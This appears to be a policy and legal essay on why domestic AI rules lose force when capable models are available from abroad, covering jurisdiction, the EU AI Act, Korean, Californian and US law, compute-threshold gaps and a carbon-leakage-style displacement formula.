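# Why domestic AI rules lose force when frontier capability is available abroad

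## What it takes to enforce a rule across a border

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely by regulating companies. A regulator tells developers to test a model, report on it or build in a safeguard, and punishes those that refuse. This works on developers with offices, staff or money in the country, but it works less well once people there can get a similar model from a developer that has none of these.

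Suppose a regulator requires general-purpose AI models to refuse to help write malicious software, and every domestic developer complies. A user in the country can still get that help by downloading a foreign model of about the same ability, published without the safeguard, and running it on a home computer. No domestic company has broken the rule, and the foreign developer may never have heard of it.

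The user could do this because a trained model is a set of files. These hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but users can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a licensed host. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer scale, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code. For enforcement, the most important step on that scale is releasing the weights. Before that, the developer can monitor how customers use the model, cut one of them off, or correct a fault for everybody at once. Afterwards, the developer can publish a correction, but nobody has to install it.

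Three roles recur in AI rules. The provider is the company or person that develops a model and makes it available. A deployer uses a model in its own product or work, as a bank does when it builds an assistant for its customers. An intermediary is a third party on which a provider or user depends, such as a website that hosts model files, a cloud company, an app store, a payment processor or an internet provider. In the example, the provider is abroad, and the regulator can reach only the user and perhaps an intermediary or two. The stakes are highest with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given date.

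### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or authority, into three powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, quotes the definitions from the American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for given persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience, for instance by a search, a seizure or an arrest. Each power has its own limits, so a state can have the authority to make law for a foreign company but not to enforce it.

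The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 is the classic source for the difference between applying a law to events abroad and enforcing it there. The *Lotus*, a French ship, had collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, and Turkish nationals had died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted one of its officers, Lieutenant Demons. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a foreigner for something he had done aboard a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule that stopped Turkey. It held that states have wide discretion to apply their law, on their own soil, to events that happened elsewhere. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a custom or treaty permits it. Turkey could try Demons because he had come to Istanbul. If the ship had gone back to France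 instead, Turkish police could not have followed him there without French consent, whatever Turkish law said about the collision.

That limit still stands. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and drafts international law, surveyed extraterritorial jurisdiction in 2006. It concluded that a state may not investigate crimes or arrest suspects in another state without that state's consent.

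The power to make rules has meanwhile grown. When a state makes an extraterritorial rule, it claims to bind people or companies outside its territory. The usual justification is the effects doctrine, which holds that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. A 1967 comment, *The "Effects" Doctrine of Jurisdiction*, traces the classic statement to the US *Alcoa* case of 1945. Judge Learned Hand called it settled law in that case that a state may impose liability, even on people who owe it no allegiance, for conduct abroad that has consequences within its borders that it condemns. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers although, as Ryngaert recounts, a British regime already governed them.

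Courts and scholars have found no strong limit on this power in international law. US judges presume that Congress legislates only for US territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise, but that is a rule for interpreting American statutes, and Congress can override it. Ryngaert found too little state practice to conclude that customary international law obliges a state to weigh other states' interests before applying its law abroad, although he thinks general principles such as non-intervention point toward such a duty. Custom does require a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and a state whose residents are harmed by a foreign model would usually have a fair claim to one. The harder legal obstacle therefore arises when a provider ignores the rule and the regulator tries to enforce it.

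### The dispute over the early internet

Lawyers debated this gap when the internet was new. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that the network was destroying the link between where people are and which government can control what they do. An internet address need not correspond to a territory. Too many messages crossed borders for any authority to inspect, and a determined user could make a connection appear to come from another country. A government that wanted to keep particular material from its citizens could cut them off from the network or try to impose its rules on the whole network. Johnson and Post thought the second option was futile and also illegitimate, because if Minnesota may regulate every gambling site that a Minnesotan can open, then Singapore or Iraq may regulate American companies on the same ground. They wanted governments to defer, within limits,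 to rules that the network's users and operators made for themselves.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that people had long done harm across borders by post, telephone and radio, and that states had coped. He granted that a state's power to enforce its law across borders is limited. Tobago can pass a law that purports to bind the whole world, he observed, but the law's effective scope depends on what Tobago can enforce. In general, a state can enforce its law against people who are in its territory or have assets there. Otherwise, it needs a foreign court to enforce its judgment or another state to extradite the person, and the prospects of either are poor. Courts are not automatically bound to recognize foreign judgments, and they often refuse one that offends their own country's policy. Extradition treaties normally require that the act be a crime in both countries.

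Goldsmith presented these narrow limits on cross-border enforcement as reassurance that website owners need not fear every country's legislature. The same limits make it hard for a regulator to enforce its rules against a foreign model provider. The requirement that conduct be a crime in both countries is most restrictive when one country has regulated it and the other has chosen not to.

Goldsmith argued that a state that cannot reach a foreign source can still act on people and equipment at home. It can penalise users, require internet providers to screen material, regulate the hardware and software that receive it, and put pressure on the financial firms that carry the payments. States had used such measures against offshore broadcasters, with varying success. Some people will evade these controls, but Goldsmith thought a rule could still work if it discouraged the forbidden activity enough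 to keep it at an acceptable level. He said that whether a rule could do this would depend on the technology. Post (2002) continued the debate in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, and Holland, in *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace?*, calls the exchange "highly influential".

Goldsmith's test applies to AI, but his mechanism applies only in part. A gambling site needs a connection and a payment every time a customer bets, so the state can interfere each time. A foreign closed model is similar, because every request travels to the provider's servers and back. An open model's weights need to cross the border only once. After that, users can run the model on their own machines and share copies within the country without any of the intermediaries Goldsmith relied on.

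### How capability leaves a regime

A capability can escape a country's control, or arise beyond it, by six routes:

- Open release: the provider publishes the weights. The regulator loses the power of recall. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again.
- Theft of weights: an outsider or a disloyal employee copies a closed model. The regulator loses the one accountable holder, and perhaps loses it early, since a thief can strike before deployment, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Leaks by authorised recipients have happened: in February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites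 in breach of the terms.
- Distillation: a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The regulator loses the assurance that guarding the weights also guards the capability.
- Independent development: a foreign laboratory gets there by its own work. The regulator loses its hold on the maker, because no domestic company need have had any part in it.
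- Relocation: a firm moves its staff, servers or legal seat abroad. The regulator loses the local presence and assets that made the firm answerable, apart from whatever the firm leaves behind.
- Remote service: a foreign provider keeps its weights at home and serves users over the internet. The regulator loses the power to inspect the provider or to compel a change in the model, though it can still try to interrupt the connection or the payments.

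The routes often combine. In March 2023 a Stanford group built Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600 by further training the LLaMA weights on sample outputs from an OpenAI model. The group soon took Alpaca offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for repeating the work stayed online. Anderljung and colleagues, who describe the case, add that later research found such imitations weaker than the models they imitate.

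How much a regulator loses also depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in a comparison group, such as open-weight or Chinese models. A domestic safeguard provides years to prepare if the lag is long, but may provide only weeks if it is short. Supply abroad does not by itself undo a rule, because users have to switch to it. Displacement, the movement of activity from regulated to unregulated suppliers in response to a rule, depends on whether the foreign model is as good, how hard it is to set up, and how much the safeguard annoyed users.

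### No reach, no sight, no effect

Enforcement can then fail in three ways, which call for different remedies.

A state has no reach over a provider when it cannot compel the provider to comply. In that case, the provider has no people or property in the country, no foreign court will enforce the fine, and the directors cannot be extradited under any treaty. Reach depends as much on the provider's circumstances as on the wording of the law, and it can change when a company opens or closes a sales office.

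No sight means that the regulator cannot detect the use. Most of what a regulator might learn about an AI model comes through its developer. Anderljung and colleagues, who treat visibility as a building block of any regulatory regime, propose disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection, all of which depend on the regulator being able to reach the developer. A closed-model provider can keep records of requests and hand them over, but a person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine leaves no such record with anyone. In practice, a regulator may have only one of sight and reach. If a provider with a large local office publishes open weights, the regulator can fine the company but does not know what people do with the model. With a remote service, the regulator may be able to see the traffic but not reach the provider.

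"No effect" means that compliance changes little because a substitute exists, which can happen even when enforcement is otherwise perfect. In the opening example, the regulator reached every domestic developer and saw that each had installed the safeguard, but this prevented nothing that the user wanted to do. The idea is closely related to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what is already available from other sources. If users can easily download an equivalent model without safeguards, a domestic model without them adds little risk, so forbidding it removes little risk.

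That reasoning is weak because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each is acceptable compared with what is already available. Two countries could each cite the other's models as a reason to relax their own rules, and each would be right that its decision added little risk at the time.

All three failures come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, and presumably many won't seek out a foreign model either. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. A rule that stops nine in ten casual users would greatly reduce a harm that grows with the number of people who cause it, such as fake sexual images of classmates, but would offer poor protection against a harm that one determined person can cause.

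Regulators may also fail to enforce a rule because they lack staff or will, which is a separate problem. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, recall that European data protection law disappointed for years because authorities under-enforced it against large technology companies. They also compare the budgets, as they stood in 2024, of the European Union's new AI Office (€46.5 million) and Britain's AI Safety Institute (€116 million). Regulators compete with rich companies for the same few experts. But a government can fix these shortages with its own money and decisions, whereas more inspectors would not give it police powers in another country, produce records that nobody kept, or make a substitute disappear. When a regulator does nothing about a foreign provider, either problem could be the cause. If the provider had local assets that the regulator left alone, that would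 point to a lack of will or resources.

A state's ability to enforce its rules abroad depends partly on the size of its market. Hacker and colleagues argue that almost any state can regulate deployers on its own soil, but only a handful can enforce their digital rules abroad. A provider that wants customers in a large market has reason to obey its rules even if the courts there cannot reach it. A small country with the same statute and a better-staffed regulator may get no reply from the provider.

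## Legal analysis: what the laws claim and whom they can reach

Suppose a company with no office, staff or bank account in the European Union trains a very capable general-purpose model, using 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It posts the weights on a public hosting site, free and under an open licence, and earns money at home by selling other services. The EU's AI Act applies to this company at nearly every step, but almost every duty depends in the end on a fine that the EU may be unable to collect.

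The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. Models that came onto the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or hiring tools, and many of its enforcement provisions apply only to systems.

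### The EU AI Act, step by step

The current text of Article 2, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's mark-up, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, a download counts. The law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* lists uploading to a public hub among the guidelines' examples. On this reading, the company came under the Act when it posted the file.

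The reading is probably right for a company, though the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. A firm that gives weights away to promote its paid services is engaged in commerce. Unpaid volunteers, or a person who uploads under a pseudonym, would have a better argument that they are not. In either case, nothing at this step stops the upload, because the Act requires no licence before release and a file does not pass through customs.

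The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models in capability, and so poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU. The company's model used five times that amount. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, and it may argue that its model is an exception. If it does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model without the company's cooperation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's experts could also download the weights and test them, which they could not do with a foreign closed model whose provider refused access. But they would still have no access to the company's training records, its internal test results or any knowledge it has of incidents.

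Classification matters even more for open-source providers because they are otherwise exempt from several duties. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is classified as posing systemic risk, the provider loses all these exemptions. The company must therefore test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Some of these duties, such as preventing theft, are a poor fit for published weights, which anyone can already download.

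A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that keeps the provider's documents for ten years, answers the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm) and cooperates with investigations. This is the Act's main attempt to give the provider a local presence, but it depends on the provider's consent, because the representative acts under its written mandate. Article 101, which sets the fines for breaches of the model rules, names providers but not their representatives, so the regulator apparently cannot collect fines from the representative. The representative must also resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, so the regulator could lose its local contact just as a dispute begins.

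If the company does not comply, the Commission has three formal powers. It can request documents and information, request access to the model for evaluation (including its source code), and request measures, which range from compliance steps to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers in reserve if dialogue is not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the procedure to EU competition law, because a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. But a dialogue requires a provider that responds, and even a compliant provider could not recall the copies that other people hold.

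The same sanction backs each power. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. The 3% figure is higher only for firms with a turnover above €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is 30% of annual turnover.

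The Commission might be unable to collect a fine from the company. Under the EU's founding treaties, the civil courts of member states enforce Commission fines and can seize property in those states, but this company has none there. Courts elsewhere, including American ones, have traditionally refused to collect another state's penalties. The EU also could not have a visiting executive arrested, as Turkey did with Lieutenant Demons, because the model rules create no offence for which the police could arrest anyone. If the company later began selling to European customers, however, a court could seize the money they owed it to cover the unpaid fine.

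A regulator that cannot reach a foreign manufacturer usually turns to the shop or the importer. The AI Act takes this approach to AI systems by placing duties on importers and distributors, but the law firm Freshfields points out that these roles do not exist for general-purpose models. A site that hosts a model's weights is therefore not a distributor of the model under the Act, and the articles on model enforcement do not let the Commission order a host to remove a file. The Commission would have to find that power in other law, such as the Digital Services Act, whose liability rules for online intermediaries the AI Act leaves unchanged.

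The Act has much more force once somebody in the EU builds a product on the weights. A German firm that turned them into a hiring tool would be the provider of an AI system, and the authorities could order it to correct the tool or take it off the market. Its customers would have duties as deployers. The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office powers to inspect premises and to impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. These powers cover systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. They would apply to the foreign company if it offered Europeans its own chatbot, but not if it only published weights.

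### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Its decree requires a foreign company without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, including annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. The law treats a representative's breach of its duties as the foreign company's own breach, which ties the company to its representative more firmly than EU law does.

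The hypothetical company might meet a revenue threshold, but downloads alone could not show that it met the user threshold, because nobody counts the people who run a copy at home. The Korean safety duties for the largest models would not apply to it, since they start at 10^26 operations. The penalties are also weak. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A large company would probably comply to stay on good terms with the ministry, but a company with no Korean business would have little reason to.

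California's SB 53, in force since the same month, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not depend on where the developer is. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. None of these requirements apply to the hypothetical company, because its model is at half of the 10^26 threshold.

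If the company had used three times as much computation and had enough revenue, all of SB 53's obligations would apply to it on paper. The state's attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million per violation. But a California court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has sufficient ties to the state, and posting a file that Californians can download may not be enough. If the attorney general won, the state would still have to find assets to satisfy the judgment. SB 53 also doesn't let the state order a model off the market. The law works best on the companies its drafters had in mind, many of which have their headquarters in California.

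### US federal law

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models. The closest federal rules concern trade, with separate rules for models entering and leaving the country.

Export controls govern what leaves the country. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict civilian technology with military uses. The department can list controlled items, and it can restrict particular users and uses through catch-all rules that cover even unlisted items of US origin. It has used these powers mainly on chips and other hardware. Its few controls on AI software were narrow and, Cremean notes, applied only to closed-weight AI.

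Published weights mostly fall outside even the catch-all rules. The regulations exclude software and technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting a file on an open website normally qualifies. The exclusion exists because a licence requirement for sending a file to one country does little if people there can download the file themselves. The Biden administration's January 2025 control on the weights of the most compute-intensive models applied only to closed models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication, however, and Americans may not knowingly support foreign weapons programmes even with public tools. The exclusion does not cover closed American models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for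 some weeks.

Export law has little effect on the hypothetical company's weights because they travel in the other direction, into the United States. The Entity List, for instance, names foreign organisations to which nobody may send items under US export control without a licence. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. An American firm then needed a licence to sell Zhipu advanced chips, but not to download Zhipu's published weights and build a product on them, because nothing went from the firm to Zhipu. Sending Zhipu unpublished code to repair a fault could be an export and could require a licence.

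Another set of rules does cover technology entering the United States. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department may block transactions in information and communications technology that pose an undue or unacceptable risk and involve a company owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The rules count installing and using a product as transactions. So the department could in principle forbid American cloud companies from offering a Chinese model, businesses from building on it, and individuals from running it.

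Its practice has been more modest. In June 2024 it banned the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and, after a delay, from updating existing copies. It set no penalty for people who kept using the software. The ban relied on the supplier's need to sell and update its product, but people can use downloaded model weights without further sales or updates. A January 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian software in connected cars largely exempted open-source software. The statute behind the 2019 order, which also supports many Treasury sanctions, exempts trade in "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. A ban on private use would probably also face a free-speech challenge. The supply-chain rules would not apply if the hypothetical company were French or Emirati, however dangerous its model.

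### Gaps in thresholds and scope

The tests that all these laws use to decide which models and companies they cover can miss capable models. The most common test is *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an authority can check it afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter that triggers closer examination, but warns that it is an imprecise measure of risk and that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. The article cites research estimating that better algorithms give developers the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, after eighteen months, and would fall below it soon after. The Korean and Californian thresholds are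 ten times higher, so models fall below them earlier.

To slow this down, the EU counts more than the initial training run. Its total also includes the compute for generating artificial training data and for later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). But it counts only training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that models were gaining ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the total unless a court stretches the wording. Caputo also thought that the returns from larger initial training runs were running out. Later progress has not supported that view, but the argument about reasoning does not depend on it. Two models with the same training total can differ greatly in what they can do when a user gives them more time.

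The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the hypothetical company's model, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so someone who removes them and reposts the weights would not normally become the provider of a new model, even though the altered version may be far more dangerous than the original.

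The Commission can respond to these gaps by designating a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and it must adjust the threshold when technology changes. Paisley (2025), in the opinion piece *Weaponizing Openness*, doubts that the Commission could keep up with the number of open-weight models arriving from China, and argues that the lighter treatment below the threshold favours them over American closed models. The concern about capacity is fair, but Paisley offers little evidence for the suggestion that Chinese firms chose open release with the EU's rules in mind. Christoph calls the unit in charge of systemic-risk models small and cites a recommendation that it and the staff working on general-purpose models grow to at least 160 people by 2030. If a foreign model below the threshold is open source, its provider has no duty to appoint an EU representative until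 the Commission designates the model, so the Commission has to identify it before having anyone in the EU to ask about it.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and argue that firms can exploit the AI Act's geographical scope to keep their activities outside it. The Commission's guidelines show how this might work for a model. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, the original developer is the provider unless it has explicitly excluded use in the EU. If it has, a company that later builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider instead.

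Some developers already write such clauses. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, released its HunyuanVideo model in December 2024 under a licence that states it does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The clause does not prevent people there from downloading the model. A student in Madrid who ignores it places nothing on the market, and the Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The model is then in use in the EU with nobody answerable for it as a provider. If a firm ignores the clause, it takes on the provider's duties, including documenting a training process it had no part in. The Commission could argue that a clause without any technical barrier does not really exclude the EU, but the Act does not settle the point.

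Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend relying less on properties of the model and more on rules about uses and their effects, because they consider compute and model size poor proxies for many harms. Such rules also have the advantage of binding employers, banks and hospitals on the regulator's own territory whichever country the model came from, though the article does not set out to prove this. They help less against a criminal using a model on a private machine, because the police would still have to find that person.

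### The pull of a large market

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2020) gives the main reason to expect more compliance than these legal limits suggest. A company that obeys EU rules to keep its European customers may follow the same rules everywhere if making separate regional versions is costly. Bradford's account requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulated market that cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to split by region. Frontier models are only partly hard to split, because developers do not want to train a model twice but can easily switch off access or add a filter in one region.

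The argument is strongest for companies that sell access to closed models in Europe. They have subsidiaries, contracts and revenue there, and Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it and can be enforced against it because it has offices and revenue in the EU.

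The EU also has leverage, though less of it, over companies that publish weights and sell something else in Europe. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, runs a cloud business with data centres in Frankfurt. The Commission could collect a fine from such a firm, which also has customers to lose. European businesses add some pressure because they need documentation from a model's provider to meet their duties for the systems they build, and may choose a supplier that provides it.

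The hypothetical company has no assets or sales in the EU. It may still comply if it hopes to enter the EU market, wants European investors or cares about its reputation. Otherwise, the threat of a fine gives it little reason to comply. A developer whose government encourages open release has even less reason, as does someone who reposts altered weights under a pseudonym.

Even a company that takes the Act seriously may decide that leaving the EU is cheaper than complying. If it runs a closed model, it can block European customers, and most of them will lose access. But if it has published the weights, Europeans can keep using the model, and the Commission loses a provider that might have answered its questions.

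## Formal models: when foreign supply cancels a domestic rule

When a rule drives users or developers beyond its reach, some of the harm it targets continues elsewhere. In climate policy, economists call this leakage. If one country makes its factories pay for their carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that do not, and emissions there rise. The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home. At a rate of 25%, a country that cuts 100 tonnes at home adds 25 tonnes elsewhere. At 100%, the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above that it raises them.

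### Leakage in climate policy

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that require firms to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. The leakage rates predicted in 25 modelling studies ranged from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. Studies of what happened after the schemes began mostly found less leakage. Their pooled estimate for international trade was close to zero, perhaps because governments had given vulnerable industries many permits for free. However, firms did steer new investment away from regulated regions in Europe and China. The OECD's *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers manufacturing in 49 countries and estimates a median leakage rate of about 3% and an average of 14%. Small open economies and heavy emitters such as metal producers raise the average.

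These rates should not reassure an AI regulator, because AI models are more like electricity than steel. Electricity is the same product whoever generates it, and it arrives by wire. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a carbon rule for California's electricity market that exempted generators in other states. In the simulation, the rule achieved about a third of the emissions reductions of a rule covering all generators, at more than twice the cost per tonne.

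Two findings probably carry over to AI. The first is that leakage falls as more countries join. In the modelling studies, extending a scheme to a further 10% of world emissions lowered the predicted leakage rate by about five percentage points. One study that Chen and colleagues cite put the EU's leakage through lost competitiveness at 28% if the EU acted alone and 3% if China joined. Few countries have frontier developers, so an agreement among them would cover most of the supply. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agreement limits national sovereignty and leaves less room to experiment with different rules. The second finding is that leakage can be negative, because a carbon price encourages firms to invent cleaner technology, which then spreads to countries without a carbon price. A safety rule could similarly lead developers to invent cheap safeguards that foreign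 developers adopt.

Other parts of the analogy fail. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, whereas the harm from a model depends on who uses it and against whom. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies the idea to AI, using "AI leakage" to mean firms relocating to avoid paying for computing allowances, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that mobile firms may shift where they train and run models. But home customers are as safe as before if a developer moves abroad and still follows home rules when serving them. If they download a foreign model instead, the rule does not prevent the harm, even though no company has moved.

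Foreign supply can also grow much faster in AI, because another copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing, while a steel mill has to make and ship every extra tonne. Climate policy can charge imports for their carbon at the border, and such measures lowered the predicted leakage rate by about nine percentage points, but there is no equivalent for downloads. Finally, it matters a great deal which users leave, because one user of a model may do more harm than a million others, whereas every tonne of carbon does the same harm.

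### A displacement formula

A small model shows how these factors combine. It is this text's own illustration, with invented numbers. Set the harm before the rule at 1. Among people who stay with regulated suppliers, the rule cuts the harm per use by a fraction *e*. A share *s* of use moves to unregulated supply, where the harm per use is *r* times the original level. The harm that remains is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*) + *s* · *r*

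The first term is the harm from people who stay, and the second is the harm from people who leave. The rule stops helping when the total returns to 1, at *s* = *e* / (*r* − 1 + *e*). The leakage rate, in the economists' sense, is then 100%. The table shows results for a fairly strong rule that prevents 80% of the harm among those who stay (*e* = 0.8).

| Share of use that moves (*s*) | Harm per use abroad (*r*) | Harm that remains | Leakage rate |
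|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 28% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 85% | 83% |
| 0.62 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

If the foreign model is as harmful as the domestic one was (*r* = 1), the rule keeps some benefit until every user has left. If the foreign model is weaker or harder to use, *r* is below 1 and the rule reduces harm even if every user leaves. The rule can increase harm only when *r* is above 1, meaning that users switch to a more harmful model. This could happen if the domestic provider had already been blocking some requests and keeping records, and the rule drove its customers to a downloaded model that does neither.

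Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects this kind of outcome when governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, because demand then moves to informal channels and foreign providers that nobody audits. Gomes argues that a monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more people under supervision, though not those who set out to evade it. Such a service lowers *s* in the formula. Gomes's evidence, mainly from chip smuggling and employees using AI tools their companies have banned, supports the claim that people get around restrictions. It does not show how much more harm they do afterwards, so the value of *r* remains a guess.

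Weak rules are the most likely to backfire. With *r* at 1.5, a rule that prevents 80% of the harm among those who stay breaks even when 62% of use moves abroad. A rule that prevents only 20% breaks even at 29%. The worst design is therefore a rule that irritates users without protecting them much. The formula also leaves out costs such as compliance. If a rule removes 4% of a harm but compliance costs the equivalent of 5% of that harm, the rule is not worth having.

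The formula's weakest assumption is that *s* does not depend on *e*. Users are more likely to leave if a rule takes away more of what they want. Suppose, in an extreme case, that the share who leave always equals the rule's strength and that *r* is 1. If a rule prevents half the harm among those who stay, 75% of the total harm remains. If it prevents 80%, 84% remains, so the stricter rule does worse. On the other hand, the formula assumes that everyone who leaves the regulated model finds another, and some people will give up. If half of all use leaves but two fifths of that half stops altogether, 40% of the harm remains instead of 60%.

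### Ordinary harm and deliberate misuse

Most people harmed by an AI model were not seeking that harm. A patient who gets dangerous advice about a drug has little reason to switch to a model without safeguards, and an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool never chose the tool. For harms like these, *s* might be about 0.1, in which case a strong rule would leave 28% of the harm.

By contrast, a criminal who wants a model to write malicious software has reason to switch to a foreign model, because the safeguard blocks what he wants. If 95% of malicious use moves to an equally capable foreign model, 96% of the harm remains. The same rule, with the same budget and inspectors, can therefore work well against ordinary harm but fail against deliberate misuse. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, likewise finds that the main domestic measures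 bind cooperative deployers.

An average switching rate over all users hides this difference. Suppose 1% of users are malicious and cause half the harm, and 95% of them switch, while 10% of everyone else does. Then only about 11% of all users switch. A regulator who put that figure into the formula would expect 29% of the harm to remain, but 62% would. A survey that finds little switching in the general population is therefore weak evidence that a rule against misuse is working. Actual switching rates have to come from usage data.

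Rules that bind deployers, such as hospitals, whatever model they use may achieve less than they appear to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its model for particular uses. Weak safety standards that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer can leave the safety work to them. In one worked case, this happened in two of three fields of use. A regulator that can reach deployers but not the foreign developer is in a similar position. But the result requires a developer that adjusts its work to what those deployers must do. A developer that publishes its weights worldwide and earns nothing from the country's hospitals would have little reason to adjust, so the rule's effect would depend on the deployers alone.

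### How a capability spreads

The analysis so far assumes that a foreign substitute exists from the start. When a capability first appears, there may be no substitute, and *s* is then close to zero even for criminals. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of how this changes.

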